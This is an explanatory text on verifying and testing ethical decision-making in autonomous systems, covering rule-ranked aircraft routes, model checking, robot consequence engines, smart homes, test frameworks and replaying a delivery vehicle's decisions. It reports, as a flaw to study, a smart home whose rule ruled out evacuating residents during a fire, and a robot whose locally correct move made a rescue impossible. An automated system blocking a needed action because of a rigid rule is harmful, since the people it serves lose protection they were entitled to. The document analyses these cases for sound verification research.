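The aircraft normally obeys the rules of the air. If it has no plans left that obey them, a separate route planner proposes emergency routes and lists the ethical concerns that each might violate. Each concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. Dennis explains in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* how the aircraft compares two routes. It ignores the concerns that both violate and looks at the worst one remaining on each side. It chooses the route with the less serious violation, or the route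 with fewer violations if the two are equally serious.

The 2013 team tried the ranking on three emergencies, which they based on discussions with a former air force navigator and a private pilot.

| Emergency | Ranks of the concerns each route violates | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left: 1, 2; turn right: 1, 3; continue: 4 | Turn left |
| Another aircraft keeps approaching after the required right turn | Turn left: 2; return to base: 4; emergency landing: 2, 3, 4 | Turn left, then return to base |
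| Fuel runs low | Empty road: 2, 4; field with power lines: 1, 2, 3, 4; field with people: 2, 5 | Empty road |

On the runway, turning left could damage the aircraft and some lights, turning right could hit a member of staff, and continuing could hit an aircraft with people on board. In the second case, the other aircraft copies the left turn, so that route fails and the system chooses the next best one.

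### Checking every choice

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program. When the outside world could vary, such as whether the other aircraft has left, it tries one possibility, then goes back and tries the other. Dennis and colleagues applied one to the second emergency, letting the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment and each route succeed or fail.

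They proved four properties, one for each concern φ in that emergency:

always (the chosen route violates φ → every other untried route violates φ or something at least as serious)

Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. That would be far too slow in flight, but engineers can run the proofs before takeoff.

Properties like these four can hold even when the aircraft chooses the wrong route. For example, they would still hold if the aircraft with little fuel wrongly chose the field with power lines, because the worst violation there has rank 4 and both other routes also violate a concern of rank 4 or higher. The paper notes that further properties can establish that the aircraft always picks the most ethical route.

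*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes how the 2016 study checked an emergency landing. The aircraft could have up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people. The model checker went through the combinations of available places and confirmed that the aircraft landed on the road only if it had no empty field to land in.

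In another check, the researchers left the plans unspecified and tried every combination of concerns that each plan might violate. This covers plans that nobody has thought of yet, but the number of cases grows quickly as concerns are added. With four concerns, there are 16 possible combinations for each plan, so three plans produce 16³ = 4,096 cases. With ten concerns, three plans produce more than a billion. The 2013 paper left open how well the method scales.

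### What the proof assumes

The model checker starts from the agent's beliefs, which other software derives from sensor data. It could prove that the delivery vehicle always tries to stop when it believes the crossing is occupied, but the proof doesn't cover cases where the perception software fails to detect a child.

The proof also relies on the list of concerns attached to each route. In the prototype, the researchers wrote those lists for each emergency. A real route planner would have to predict whether a field contains people, and the proof's guarantee would depend on that prediction being correct.

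Nallur objects that the method assumes a single foreseen context and only one possible plan. The point about context is fair, since the prototype's designers had to know every context in advance and the aircraft could be in only one at a time. But the model checker compared several routes, so the point about plans seems mistaken.

A bigger weakness for the delivery vehicle is that the ranking records only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely the violation is. Suppose a lorry is following so closely that the vehicle can't stop at the crossing, and its designers have listed delay as a minor concern. Keeping speed and slowing down both risk a collision, so the collision concern doesn't affect the ranking. Slowing down also causes delay, so keeping speed ranks higher, although it makes a collision ten times more likely. A model checker would still confirm that the vehicle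 had followed its policy.

### Correct choices with a bad outcome

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could examine it. The engine had previously kept e-puck robots from letting others fall into a hole. In the rebuilt version, each of four abstract actions could have any combination of four bad outcomes, giving 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. The engine never chose an action that put a human in the hole unless every other action did too. However, a series of choices can still end in harm even if each one is correct.

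A separate test placed the engine in a simulated world of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. One human never fell in, but the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875.

The robot caused this with its first move. It went to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. Nobody was in danger yet, so the move broke no rule. The engine simulated only one action at a time, so it couldn't predict that moving there would make a rescue impossible. A tester who checked each choice separately would have found no fault.

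### The house that would not evacuate

The rules can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home responding to a fire at night. Its designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and switching on the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The home applied the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The residents needed light to find their way out, so the home ruled out the evacuation because the lights were a means to their safety.

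The program had applied its principle correctly. A possible fix is to assign the −1 to the electricity used, which is a side effect of the lights and does nothing to help people leave. Dennis and Fisher conclude more generally that residents could read every line of such a model, approve it and still miss the consequence. They therefore separate checking that the program applies its rules from checking that the rules give acceptable results in particular situations.

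In 2021, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues carried out the second kind of check in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. The values in their smart home changed with the context. For instance, being able to see had no value while everyone was asleep. They proved that in every sequence of contexts, a fire leads the home to attempt an evacuation.

The proof worked for a utilitarian version of the home and for a Kantian one, which may not use people merely as a means. The two versions differed on smaller matters. The utilitarian home switched on a games console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent watched television, but the Kantian home did so only while the parent was wrapping presents, because that also benefited the children.

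If a property fails, the model checker returns a situation in which it failed, such as a fire at night with the lights off. But someone must first think to check how the system behaves in a fire. Researchers are still extending these methods, and *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

### Choosing scenarios and judging the results

For everything outside the proof, engineers need test scenarios and a way to decide whether the system passed. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, proposed a framework for this in 2023:

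1. A generator searches for scenarios that are likely to expose a violation or force a choice between conflicting duties.
2. The system runs through them, and testers need not know how it works inside.
3. An analyser compares its behaviour with an ethical model and marks each run as a pass or a fail.
4. People affected by the system review some of the passes and fails.
5. If they disagree with a verdict, a learning program adjusts the ethical model, and the cycle starts again.

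The cycle ends when people agree with the verdicts, even if the system still fails some of the tests.

Their example is a vehicle that has to let an ambulance pass. Blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. A test based on duties passes the vehicle if

value of the ideal action − value of its last action ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. If the vehicle blocks the ambulance to avoid scratching a car, the difference is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, which is a fail for any tolerance below 0.5. If it blocks the ambulance because the only way past would injure a pedestrian, blocking is the ideal action and the vehicle passes.

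This test applies only to the last action. A delivery vehicle that had turned into the crowded street beside the school could still pass the test by choosing the best of its remaining bad options. The framework's test for consequences adds up the value of a sequence of actions, so it could detect the wrong turn if the scenario started before it. A third test compares the vehicle with an exemplary driver. Akintunde and colleagues report no experiments with any of the three tests.

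They also leave stakeholders to decide what the right answers are, which is hard to avoid. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's, though the same machine might fail with a different ethicist. Nallur points out that many projects count their work as a success if the machine resolves a dilemma in a particular way.

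### How many tests are enough

Passing a sample of tests can show that a system's failure rate is probably below some limit, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. If a vehicle completes n independent, representative tests without a collision, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its collision rate is below about 3/n. To support a limit of 0.002 per crossing, they need about 1,500 collision-free tests. The Dutch motion planner completed 96 simulated runs without hitting a pedestrian who crossed from the left. Even if those runs had been a random sample of real crossings, they would be compatible with a collision rate of 3 per cent.

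Scenarios generated to be difficult are not representative, so engineers can't calculate a failure rate from them, but they reveal faults more quickly than random ones. A sensible programme would use difficult scenarios to improve the vehicle and a separate random sample to estimate its risk.

### Asking for a reason

A tester who sees a strange decision will want to know why the system made it. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, built a system that works out the reasons from the plan and the principle. Under deontology, for example, a single bad action makes a plan impermissible. If a plan contains two, the system can report both, so that people know to remove both.

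Users can also ask why the plan contains action A rather than B. The system then searches for a plan that includes B and satisfies the principle. If it finds none, it searches again without the principle and explains how the resulting plan violates it. In the lever version of the trolley problem, the explanation under the do-no-harm principle is that pulling the lever would cause the one person's death, while refraining would not cause the deaths of the five.

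The system uses a simpler version of do-no-harm than the one that took a planner 13 minutes to check. It counts a harm as caused by the plan if the harm is present at the end and any action in the plan produces it. This avoids checking every combination of actions, but it can also count harms that would have happened anyway.

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after removing those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Participants read a robot's judgement of the lever case with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm, then predicted its judgement of the footbridge case. Those who read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot was significantly more likely to permit pushing the man than those who read either of the others. Adding the alternative action to the explanation made no significant difference.

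People can therefore learn something about a robot's principle from one short explanation. But the deontological explanation was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. Participants had to supply for themselves that pushing someone is bad, and the robot counts pushing as bad only because its designers entered that value. A delivery vehicle's explanation should include the values and risk estimates behind its decision.

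### Tracing a bad decision to its source

Suppose the delivery vehicle passes the parked van at 30 kilometres an hour just after school. A child steps out, and the emergency brake stops the vehicle 20 centimetres short. The approved principle limits the collision risk at each crossing to 0.002 and then prefers the fastest action. According to the log, the planner chose to keep speed, with an estimated risk of 0.001, and the controls carried this out. (If they had done something else, engineers would start with the controls.)

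The engineers replay the decision on a computer and correct one part of the system at a time. They keep each correction in place for the next replay.

| Replay | What changes | Estimated risk of keeping speed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.001 | Keep speed |
| Correct facts | A person labels the scene and adds a bicycle that perception missed | 0.001 | Keep speed |
| Unlimited time | The planner gets an hour instead of 50 milliseconds | 0.001 | Keep speed |
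| Richer world model | The model includes school closing times | 0.01 | Slow down |

The fault is in the world model. In the model, someone is behind a parked van in 1 of every 200 encounters, and a vehicle that keeps its speed would hit that person one time in 5, so the risk is 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. After school, someone is there in 1 of every 20 encounters, so the real risk is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the vehicle slowed down, it would hit the person one time in 50, which lowers the risk to 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, within the limit.

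If the vehicle had slowed down in the replay with correct facts, perception would have been at fault. If it had slowed down only with unlimited time, the engineers would need a faster search or a safer fallback. If it had kept speed in all four replays, the principle would be the most likely cause. A limit of 0.02, for instance, permits keeping speed even when the planner has the correct risk estimate. The engineers would then have to find out whether people accept that limit or someone wrote it down wrongly. They should also run a model checker on the decision program, because a programming error could also make the vehicle keep speed in every replay.

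The procedure can mislead in several ways:

- Correct facts must mean what good sensors could have detected at the time. If the engineers tell the planner that a child is behind the van, it will stop, and they will blame perception for failing to see through metal.
- A failure can have two causes. Once a replay gives a good decision, the engineers should undo the earlier corrections one by one. Here, removing the bicycle again changes nothing, so the model alone was at fault.
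- A planner that samples possible futures may choose differently each time. The log has to include the random numbers it used, and the engineers should repeat the replay with others.
- Engineers can always find some extra fact that changes the decision. They should test the richer model on other recordings, to see whether it slows the vehicle when children are about without slowing it all day.

Keeping speed would have been just as bad a decision if no child had appeared. Slowing down would have been reasonable even if it had led to one of the rare collisions. Testers who investigate only accidents and near misses will therefore overlook most of the bad decisions.

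### What to record

To find those decisions, testers need records from ordinary trips as well:

- **Missed and false facts.** Testers should break these down by the kind of person involved and by how long each error lasted. Missing a child for a full second is much worse than missing the same child in ten separate frames over a minute, and an overall error rate hides the difference.
- **Missed deadlines.** Each entry should include the number of road users nearby and what the vehicle did instead, since delays may be longest in crowded streets.
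- **Cases with no permissible plan.** The record should list every option the planner considered and the part of the principle that each one broke. If slowing down is missing from the list, the designers may have left it out of the model.
- **Loss in task performance.** Testers can run the same trips in simulation without the principle and compare the times. They should report the average loss and also the largest loss from any state, which is the price of morality.
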